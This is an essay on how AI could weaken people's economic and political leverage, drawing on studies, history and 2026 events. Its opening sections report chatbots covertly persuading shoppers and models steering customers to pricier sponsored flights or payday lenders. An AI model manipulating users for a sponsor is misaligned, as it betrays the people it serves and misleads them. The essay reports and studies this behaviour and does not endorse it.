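AI companies have started selling advertising in chatbots, so an agent may also have a sponsor to please. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose one to keep. Without telling most of them, the researchers picked a fifth of the books at random and promoted them in one of five ways. The last column shows how much of what people identified as promoted really was, counting zero for anyone who noticed no promotion:

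| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Put them near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

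The chatbot's persuasion had far more effect than where it displayed the books, and labels did little to reduce that effect. People didn't seem unhappy with the results. Those a chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as others to keep their book instead of taking $1, and few changed their minds when they learned about the promotion. But the researchers had picked the promoted books at random, so those books were probably about as good as the others, and steering people towards something overpriced would do more harm.

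Several models will do that too. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, told 12 models that they worked for a travel site with sponsors, then had a simulated customer ask for a flight. The ten freely available models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price 46.9% of the time. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, this fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. This defence is easy to use, but customers have to know that they need it. In another test, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to a customer in financial trouble in all 200 trials.

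An agent may be able to favour a sponsor through the questions it asks a shopper, even if its recommendations are fair. In a small simulation, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) found that a well-chosen question raised sponsored choices from 40% to 70% of 40 cases.

An AI shopping agent can reveal how much its user would pay, even when it is acting in the user's interest. Alavi and Nozari (2026) ran 720 simulated conversations for *When Agents Shop for You*, in which an agent shopped for headphones. When they described the shopper to the agent without mentioning a budget, another AI system could estimate from the conversation what the shopper would pay. For every extra $100 the shopper was willing to spend, the estimate rose by about $100. It rose by only $21 when the agent was given a budget figure and told to keep it secret. A seller could use such estimates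 to charge each customer the most they would pay.

Delegation could still help consumers in some cases. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. An agent that answers only to its user could quickly check fifty shops, cancel a subscription that the company has made hard to end, and stick to a boycott without forgetting. If millions of people gave their agents the same instruction, they could put more pressure on a company than most boycotts do today.

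People may also keep many choices for themselves. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that 28–38% of those offered AI help never used it to make a proposal.

Employers and investors face similar risks when they delegate. If a hiring agent behaves like the agents in the simulated market, a manager who asks for the best applicant may get the first acceptable one. A saver's agent might favour funds that pay its maker a commission. The saver would still own the money and could vote her shares, but she would have less say over which companies her money went to unless she checked the agent's choices.

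### Richer but less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose economic influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even get richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

When something people need is in fixed supply, a smaller share of total spending can leave them with less of it. Suppose people account for 60 of the 100 units spent in an economy, and every buyer spends a tenth of its budget on land. People then get 60% of the land. Later they spend 120, but AI companies have grown so much that total spending is 1,000. People can now buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but they get only 12% of the land, a fifth of what they had. If food and housing need that land, spending twice as much may not help people much.

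This need not happen. AI companies might want much less land than people do, and better farming could produce more food on what remains. Governments could also reserve land for homes and farms, if people still had enough influence to make them.

A more basic objection is that a group can lose relative power without becoming poorer. English aristocrats lost power to manufacturers and financiers after industrialisation, but many remained comfortable, and the rest of the population eventually became much richer. If AI makes the economy grow fast enough, people with a small share of it could still live better than they do now. Retired people already live on savings and pensions. Most people could not defend their savings by force against the rest of society, but they rarely need to because the law protects them.

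The reply is that wealth lasts only as long as somebody enforces the owner's rights to it. In 1909, the House of Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land, and two years later Parliament took away its power to block budgets. The top tax rate on estates at death rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949. Many families sold land to pay the tax, though some who owned land in central London stayed extremely rich. Losing political power didn't ruin every aristocrat, but it let other people decide how much of their wealth they could keep.

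Most people would also start with much less to protect than the aristocrats had. Their most valuable asset is usually their ability to work, and property law can't preserve its value if nobody wants to pay for it. AI companies might still defend property rights, because they need enforceable contracts and don't want their data centres seized. That would help a family with shares in those companies, but not one whose only income had been wages.

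## What changes when AI does the work of officials, judges and soldiers?

A ruler who wants to take people's property, or otherwise ignore them, depends on clerks, judges and police to carry out his orders, and they don't always do what he wants.

A tax inspector can decide that a struggling shopkeeper made an honest mistake, and a policeman can avoid finding a man he has orders to arrest. They also hear from their families and neighbours how a new policy is affecting people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most abhorrent governments in history relied on people. This left people with some influence, and governments that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

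### The soldiers of Petrograd

On Sunday 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volinsky Regiment fired on a crowd in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, and killed dozens of people. Residents had been protesting for days about bread and the war. The soldiers discussed the shooting in their barracks that night. On Monday morning they refused to go out again, killed their commander and set off to persuade the neighbouring regiments to join them. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had revolted, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on Thursday.

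Machines that fired on Sunday would have gone out again on Monday. Nicholas also could not know beforehand which regiments would obey him, whereas a ruler with an automated force could simulate the same order a thousand times and retrain the system if it refused even once. Automation might not have saved Nicholas, because he would still have needed the railways and his senior generals, who advised him to abdicate.

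Refusal doesn't always stop a ruler, because he needs enough of his soldiers to obey but not all of them. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison. Other commanders took their soldiers in, and those soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

People can't easily make up for obedient soldiers by arming themselves. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and survive, reports little correlation between heavily armed citizens and democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi four years later. Still, von Knebel considers automated armies and cheaper repression a smaller threat to democracy than the automation of ordinary work and rising inequality. That ranking is his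 judgement, since nobody has yet seen a fully automated army.

### Two scandals without modern AI

Officials use their discretion far more often than soldiers refuse orders, and governments began automating that discretion years ago. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. These benefits depend on fortnightly earnings, but the scheme took each person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over 26 fortnights.

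Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The computer averages her A$13,000 over the whole year, which gives an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income, it calculates a debt of A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year. Under Robodebt the number reached 20,000 a week, and people who received a letter had to prove it wrong, often with payslips from several years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people.

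Some of them appealed and won. From early 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government accepted the rulings in those cases and didn't appeal to a higher court, but it kept using averaging on everyone else for more than two years. The right to appeal helped the people who used it but didn't stop the policy. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

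The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a statistical model that scored applications for risk and treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials then demanded back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Many who went to court lost, because the highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

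Neither scheme involved modern AI. Robodebt used arithmetic simple enough to check by hand, and the Dutch model only selected people for investigation. The Dutch affair is also a reason not to trust human staff too much. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents, but her superiors ignored her.

Automation did most harm in Australia, where the Robodebt scheme produced wrong decisions much faster than people could contest them. A modern AI system might have read the payslips and correctly worked out people's income for each fortnight. But Robodebt's mistake was easy to explain to a judge once somebody had found the formula, whereas a lawyer might struggle to show why a large AI model had rejected a claim.

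### Benefits offices and an AI minister

In 2025 and 2026, governments have mostly used AI to sort cases, flag suspicious ones and draft documents, and have left the final decision to an official. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, uses machine learning to select benefit claims for checking. A claimant who loses her benefit can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal, but she may never learn that the model selected her claim, which makes the selection harder to challenge.

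European Union law usually lets people demand human review of a decision that a computer made alone, if the decision seriously affects them. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling matters because an official who approves whatever the computer recommends is not checking its decisions, although the law may treat them as hers.

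Albania seems at first sight to have gone much further. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave a cabinet post to Diella, an AI avatar that had started out as a chatbot that January. According to the German broadcaster DW, he promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

There is little sign that Diella decides anything. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a text from the government's Media and Information Agency, describes his plans for the system, in which Diella would collect companies' records from more than 40 public registers and oversee how officials write specifications, set price limits and evaluate bids. The government says that humans will still make the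 decisions.

Albania's public broadcaster still calls Diella "minister", as in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026). A second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella, according to *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026).

DW reported that Prime Minister Rama is directly responsible for Diella, so he can overrule the AI minister that is meant to keep his own government honest. A company that loses a tender can appeal to a procurement commission and then to the courts, but this safeguard fails if people are too afraid to use it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

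Those tenders belonged to AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of taking bribes and rigging contracts for a criminal group. The allegedly rigged contracts didn't include Diella's own development, and by August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but indicted nobody. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that, on Diella's first anniversary as a minister, its makers were under investigation for the offence it was supposed to prevent.

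A report that Alfapress' *New York Times* republished raises the question of whether somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Whoever controls the system could presumably do so by changing that one system, whereas a corrupt minister today has to win over or frighten many officials.

An article by Charter 97 (2026) cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who said in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the government had yet to build the system eleven months later. Judging by Rama's figures, ordinary reforms seem to have done more. He says procedures without open competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and Diella was a minister for only the last few months of that period.

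### Judges and lawmakers

Courts use AI mainly to search documents, summarise cases and draft text. Brazil's Supreme Court introduced a system called MARIA in December 2024 to help write case summaries. National rules from 2025 require judges to supervise such tools. China's highest court told judges in 2022 that AI may assist them but not decide cases for them. In both countries a judge can reject the AI's draft, and the losing side can appeal as before.

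An appeal still depends on somebody noticing the mistake. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors after lawyers in the cases pointed them out. Both judges later said their staff had used AI to draft the rulings. A tenant without a lawyer might have assumed the judge was right.

Appeals would also protect people less if both courts relied on the same AI. Suppose the first court gets 10% of cases wrong, everyone who loses unfairly appeals, and the appeal court misses one error in ten. Then 1% of cases end wrongly. If both courts use the same AI and it repeats its mistakes on appeal, the appeal court might miss eight errors in ten, and 8% of cases would end wrongly.

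The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to draft and amend laws, and expected this to cut the time needed by up to 70%. Its rulers can reject any draft, but most residents are foreigners who cannot vote and have little say in the result. Elected politicians can also overrule AI if they know it was used. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text.

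AI may also read what citizens tell lawmakers. In 2025 the British government tested Consult, a tool that sorts answers into themes, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials can check and change the themes. People have no formal way to appeal if the tool misses their point, though a tired official reading that many responses could miss it too.

### Cameras and protest

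Police already use AI on the public. London's Metropolitan Police scan the faces of people walking past a camera and compare them with a list of wanted people. An officer decides whether to stop anyone, and the force made 962 arrests this way in the year to September 2025. Someone the police stop by mistake can complain or sue, but someone who stays away from a protest because a camera might recognise them has no decision to appeal.

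The best evidence on how such cameras affect protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with records of what local governments bought. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts between 2013 and 2019. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their areas.

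It is harder to tell whether the cameras then prevented protests, because nobody can count protests that didn't happen. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI than it did elsewhere.

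This is good but not conclusive evidence that the technology works as the police intend. The records of unrest come from news reports, so tighter censorship in the same places could reduce the number of recorded protests even if just as many took place. The study also can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because the police had already detained the organisers.

Beraja and colleagues also found that AI firms with government contracts went on to develop more new products, for both commercial customers and the state. A government that buys AI to control protest may therefore also speed up the AI industry. MIT News describes this as a connected cycle.

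Later work by the same team found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Gomes (2026), in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, built a mathematical model of the cycle but added no new evidence from real countries. In the model, a deeply autocratic country can make fast AI progress if its surveillance works well, but if the government can't extract useful data, harsher rule comes with declining AI and lower output.

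In a 2021 article, the political scientist Xu Xu reported that after an earlier generation of digital surveillance arrived in Chinese counties, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. This fits the pattern in Oman, where the Sultan built schools and clinics while he feared a revolution. A ruler who can find and arrest revolutionaries has less reason to win over everybody else.

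Surveillance can make it harder for human staff to constrain a government by refusing orders, long before robots replace any soldiers. Suppose it takes 1,000 police officers to stop a march of 10,000 people. Many of the officers may sympathise with the marchers, and if a few hundred refuse to stop them, the march goes ahead. If cameras identify the 50 organisers beforehand, the government can pick a few dozen of its most loyal officers to arrest them at home.

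Armies have automated more of the fighting. In the war in Ukraine, some drones can follow a target on their own after a person has chosen it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Commanders can decide not to launch them, but a drone that has lost contact may be impossible to call back, and the person it is following has no way to appeal. A drone that can hit a tank still can't do the work of policing a city, which includes making arrests and guarding buildings for months.

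### When machines might protect people better

Human discretion helps people whom officials like or who can pay a bribe. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied an Indian state's randomised rollout of fingerprint-linked payment cards, a much simpler technology than AI. The cards got benefits to people faster, and less money went missing on the way. An AI system that checks building permits can't be bribed, although the person who enters the data might be.

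Machines could also treat similar cases more consistently. The 2007 study *Refugee Roulette* found that Colombians seeking asylum at one Miami court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. AI could also shorten the wait for a decision. To get unemployment benefits to people sooner, Nevada hired Google in 2024 to build a system that drafts rulings on appeals for an official to check.

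But applying a rule consistently does harm if the rule is bad. A computer that applied the Dutch all-or-nothing rule perfectly would have ruined every family that forgot a signature, including those a kind official had let off. Faster appeals would have helped Australians only if someone independent also had the power to stop the averaging for everyone, including people who never complained.

Developers could build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers usually refuse one unit at a time, while thousands of copies of the same AI would probably all refuse together, which could stop a coup more reliably than soldiers' consciences do. But if somebody secretly changed the AI's rules, every copy would probably follow the unlawful orders.

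An AI built to refuse unlawful orders can protect citizens only if the ruler cannot change its rules on his own. A law could require a court and the opposition parties to approve any change, and let independent engineers check that the approved version is the one running. The ruler must also have no obedient alternative, such as another AI system or a loyal regiment. Even then, the law may allow what he orders. The Tsar's order to clear the streets of Petrograd was probably lawful, so an AI built to refuse only unlawful orders might have carried it out.

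AI companies can refuse as well, at least for now. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but a government that wanted an AI system without such limits could look for another supplier or build the system itself.

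## If people can still vote, is that enough?

A government that no longer needed people's work, taxes or obedience might still have to win elections. Pensioners show how much people can gain from having a vote. Few of them work, yet many rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools. In the United States, poverty among older people fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research that attributes the whole fall to more generous Social Security, the public pension system. He thinks that the country can't afford the system in its present form, but that politicians can't dismantle it because voters would punish them.

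If AI took most people's jobs, those people would be in much the same position as pensioners, but there would be more of them. A party that wanted to cut their income would have to ask most of the electorate to vote to become poorer. The vote might therefore protect people even after they had lost all their other leverage.

Workers accept paying for pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and because they would otherwise have to support their own parents. Owners of AI companies don't expect to become unemployed and need support themselves, so the comparison with pensions is less reassuring than it seems.

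The right to vote also needs protecting. An election changes who governs only if officials count the votes honestly, the loser leaves and the police obey the winner. If powerful people accept election results because they need or fear the public, voting rights could weaken as citizens lose their other sources of influence. Whether that is why they accept them is partly a historical question, because for most of history rulers didn't let poor people vote at all.

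### Why the rich gave poor people the vote

Poor voters can use an election to tax the rich, so it is puzzling that the rich ever let them vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did so to prevent revolution. Their model has a rich elite, who hold power, and a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the elite in some years but not in others. When a revolution is possible, the elite can give the poor either money or the vote.

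Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year. The highest tax that the rich can't dodge would raise her income to 20. A revolution would raise it to only 16, because the fighting would destroy some of the country's wealth. In a year when the poor threaten to revolt, the elite can offer her 20, but she knows the payments will stop once the threat has passed. If the threat returns only one year in five, she will average 12 a year, so she does better to revolt while she can. If the poor majority can vote, they can keep the tax in place, so she gets 20 every year and has no reason to revolt.

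Oddly, the model implies that poor people who are always ready to revolt may never get the vote. If the danger returned four years in five, the payments would average 18, which is better for the poor than a revolution, so the elite could keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Sultan Qaboos did something similar in Oman when he built clinics but kept control of policy. But nobody can measure how often a revolution was possible, so it is easy to fit the theory to a country once you know what happened there. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later circulated a correction to the paper, so the paper's general logic is more reliable than its exact thresholds.

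Automated police could make revolution so costly that it would leave the poor person with 8. She would then be better off keeping her 10, and the elite would have no reason to offer her money or votes. But AI could also make revolution more attractive by making the elite far richer, since she would gain more from overthrowing them.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains how rulers' fear of the people could create democracy, but not what happens to democracy once that fear has gone. We therefore can't conclude from it that people will then lose the vote. The model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. It depends on this assumption because if the elite could cancel the vote as easily as a payment, the poor would have no more reason to trust the vote than the payment. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by saying that once people have votes and parties, it is hard to shut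 them out again.

### Did revolutions spread the vote?

British politicians talked openly about revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform bill was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Farm workers had rioted across southern England the year before. The 1832 Act raised the electorate to 813,000, which still left out some 23 million people. Lord John Russell tried to extend the vote further in the 1850s, but the House of Commons saw no need. After a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million in 1867.

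This is suggestive, but Grey was trying to win over nervous landowners, so he had reason to play up the danger. Riots and reforms can also have the same cause, such as a recession that makes workers angry and splits the government.

Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoided this problem by looking at revolutions in other countries. A revolution in Paris could frighten the king of Denmark, but Danish politics hadn't caused it. They compared major revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 with changes in the share of adults who could vote in 12 western European countries, counting only men until women got the vote. They adjusted for income, schooling, war and several other factors.

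One extra revolution elsewhere in Europe widened the vote by just under 2 percentage points in the short run and by about 33 points in the long run. The long-run figure is much larger because countries rarely reversed a reform, so the model carries most of each year's gain into the next. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, an extra revolution roughly doubled the odds of a major reform that year. Nearby revolutions had more effect than distant ones, as we would expect if rulers were judging their own risk of revolution.

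But news from abroad could have encouraged campaigners as well as frightened those in power. The French revolution of 1848 encouraged British campaigners for the vote to hold mass rallies, and 80,000 people volunteered as special constables to defend the existing order. Parliament didn't extend the vote for another 19 years. The published version of the study, *Workers of the world, unite!* (2014), is more cautious than the working paper and calls the evidence "consistent with" the theory.

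Fear of revolution also explains little about how women got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties probably mattered more. This is a large exception, since women are half the electorate.

### Soldiers who wanted something in return

Rulers also needed men to fight. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption* traces the idea that weapons shape political rights back to Aristotle, who associated cavalry with rule by the few and warships rowed by ordinary citizens with radical democracy. Ticchi and Vindigni's *War and endogenous democracy* (2008) gives the modern version of the argument, in which a conscript army is only useful if the conscripts make an effort, so the elite have to give them a reason to. The vote is a good reason because it lets soldiers make sure the government keeps its promises to them.

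Countries needed huge armies for little more than a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before the railways, an army of a million would have starved, because soldiers got most of their food from the land they marched through. Armies grew substantially after 1859, when France first made major use of trains in a war, and could eventually include a tenth of a country's population. They shrank after about 1970, as missiles made it possible to hit distant targets precisely.

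Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether conscription led to wider voting rights, using worldwide data since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only during wars. This fits a bargain of votes for service better than a fear of revolt, since conscripts are most dangerous to a government when they come home with nothing to do. Conscription had no visible effect on women's suffrage or other democratic reforms, and didn't protect democracies from coups. The result rests on only 47 extensions of the vote, so a few more cases could easily change it. In one of Aidt and Jensen's two models, being at war widened the vote by about 4 percentage points, but in the other it had no clear effect.

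### Can democracy outlive its causes?

Conscription offers a partial test of what happens when governments stop needing people. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. France and Germany have also since stopped calling up conscripts, and nobody there lost the vote as a result.

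That is good evidence that people can keep a right after the original reason for it has gone. But these governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers. No democracy has yet stopped needing most of its citizens in all these roles at once.

Governments have also taken votes away from people they needed. After Louisiana adopted a new constitution in 1898, with literacy and property tests for voters, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 to about 1,300 within a few years. Landowners depended on Black workers as much as before, but those workers lost the vote because white politicians wanted to exclude them and the federal government, which had once sent troops to protect their rights, no longer stepped in. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, once the immediate danger had passed.

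People can also keep the vote while it loses most of its value. Nearly all German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament after 1871, but parliament couldn't choose the government's ministers. In Denmark, a small group of large landowners controlled the government from 1870 to 1901 against the wishes of most of parliament. Similarly, a future government could hold honest elections while AI companies, or AI systems that no minister dares to overrule, decide the most important questions.

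von Knebel separates the causes that helped democracy to spread from those that have kept it going, and asks what automation would do to each. The table gives his main answers:

| What has helped democracy | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| Growing equality made the rich less afraid of what voters would take | Income may shift to the owners of AI |
| Governments needed mass armies | Drones and other weapons may replace many soldiers |
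| Employers needed educated workers | AI may do much of the skilled work |
| Democracies have often innovated more | AI could do research for an autocrat too |
| Democracies have handled information better | AI could help autocrats make sense of far more of it |

He concludes that all these supports are at risk. He thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to vanish, since Soviet planners failed partly because they lacked the computing power to run an economy from the centre. That may be too pessimistic, because Soviet factory managers also lied about their output, and better computers don't help much if people are too frightened to report honest figures.

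His argument about equality is also uncertain. He points out that rich people have less to fear from voters if they can move their wealth abroad, but he expects AI wealth to be hard to move, like an oilfield. Trained models are much easier to move than oilfields, though, so by his reasoning the owners of AI may have less reason to attack democracy.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove the rise of democracy, mainly because the link between gun ownership and democracy is weak. But unarmed crowds can also frighten a government, especially if its soldiers might join them, as they did in Petrograd. Aidt and Jensen's study is better evidence. It also found little sign that richer or better-educated countries extended the vote sooner, which counts against two of the explanations von Knebel prefers, though Aidt and Jensen admit that slow changes in wealth and education are hard to connect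 to a reform in a particular year.

He does mention one way AI could make governments more afraid of the public. If autonomous weapons became cheap enough for rebels to use, rulers might again want to keep people content. But terrorists could use the same weapons, so this would be a dangerous way to preserve democracy.

### An elite that needs nobody

Carvalho describes how democracy might collapse if AI removed all these supports together. He presents this as an unlikely worst case. He assumes that AI and robots become able to do nearly all mental and physical work, and that rich people act mostly in their own material interest.

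Like Drago and Laine, he expects the rich to lose their material reason to pay for schools, pensions or a basic income once machines do the work. He points out that a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a clerk to keep his accounts, and that custom obliged him to protect them in return. The owners of AI would have neither this need nor this obligation. Surveillance would discourage protest, and endless personalised entertainment would give people less reason to leave the house.

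The rich may also become hard to tax. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and spends the profits on food, clothes and servants, and the government taxes it at several points. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would hardly buy or sell anything, so there would be few transactions to tax. A government strong enough to collect the money could still tax the land and the factory.

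Carvalho explains why the rich might want to stop paying for everyone else, but not how they would get this past voters who, he says, would never let politicians abolish their pensions. The rich would have to buy politicians, mislead voters, ignore election results or take the vote away. All of these have happened somewhere, but opponents could resist them. The rich would also have to agree with one another. Elections let rival powerful groups settle who governs without fighting, so those groups might want to keep elections even if they no longer cared what the public thought.

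Carvalho's remedies deal mainly with the risk that a few people control too much. He wants competition authorities to look beyond a company's market share. For example, someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of ten others, each of which owns 51% of ten more, could control companies worth $300 billion while owning only about 30% of that value. Each company might have a small share of its own market, so authorities relying on the usual measures would miss this concentration of control.

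He also suggests choosing some members of parliament by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. These members would have no campaigns for AI companies to fund, although a company could still offer them jobs afterwards. Random selection would do less about the underlying problem, because if the army and the AI companies no longer cared what the public wanted, they could ignore a parliament chosen by lot as easily as an elected one.

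### Voters and AI in 2026

American voters had a chance to respond to AI in November 2026, while most of them still had jobs. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

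Transformer reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the elections and groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well. This is evidence against AI money already outweighing votes, but it isn't conclusive, because the swing between the parties was so large that many candidates would have won or lost whoever had backed them. Transformer also judged that AI decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. It thinks strong AI laws are now much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign them.

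Investors seem to think elections can cost AI companies money. When technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters reported that investors had several worries, including whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

Polls suggest that politicians would find support for tougher rules. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data (November 2026) found more Americans negative than positive about AI in all five surveys it compared. Yet *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (May 2026) describes a majority as optimistic about AI's overall impact and notes that answers depend on how a survey frames the question. People who agree that AI is moving too fast may also want different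 remedies, such as stopping a local data centre or taxing AI companies. An industry with a clear list of demands can take advantage of that disagreement, and the May paper argues that the growing concentration of capital has given technology companies more interest in shaping the rules that govern them.

The midterms therefore show that voters can still push back against a very rich industry. They can't show whether votes would be enough on their own, because almost everyone who voted in 2026 lived in a society that still needed its people to work and pay tax. They also suggest that people have time to pass laws that would protect their influence later, if they can agree on them.

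### Better-informed voters and fake ones

AI could make votes more effective by helping people use them. A voter could ask AI to compare her representative's promises with his voting record, or to find where a council budget closes her library. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer could use AI to write a detailed objection to a planning application. Large companies have long paid people to do this sort of work, so cheap AI might help ordinary citizens more.

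In the AP-NORC survey, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms. NPR (November 2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, reported a test of seven chatbots for a nonprofit, in which 14% of October's answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, as were about a third of Claude's. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Someone who goes to the wrong polling station because of a chatbot may not get to vote.

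A chatbot can also mislead people by design. Salvi and colleagues' experiment with ebooks showed that a chatbot can strongly steer people's choices. People may hold their political views more firmly than their taste in novels, but a company with a popular chatbot could influence a close election by shifting only a few percent of voters.

Public consultations are easier to corrupt than elections because anyone can send in as many responses as they like. Suppose 2,000 people answer a consultation about a new data centre and 70% of them oppose it. If somebody uses AI to add 20,000 varied letters in favour, support rises from 30% to about 94%. Consultations were flooded with fake responses even before modern chatbots. When the US communications regulator asked for views on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly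 18 million were fake, including over 7 million submitted by one college student.

Many of those comments were easy to spot because they repeated the same text or used invented names. AI-written letters are harder to detect. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent roughly 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by people and others by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. The legislators' offices were only about 2 percentage points less likely to answer the AI-written emails.

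Officials could ask everyone who writes in or responds to a consultation to prove who they are. That would stop most fake responses, but it would also put off people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a nurse who wants to criticise her hospital. Without a check like this, officials may start to ignore letters and consultations altogether. Elections are much harder to flood, because each voter has to be on the register and gets one ballot. But a ballot only lets voters choose between a few candidates every few years, and they can't use it to explain that a new bus route misses the clinic.
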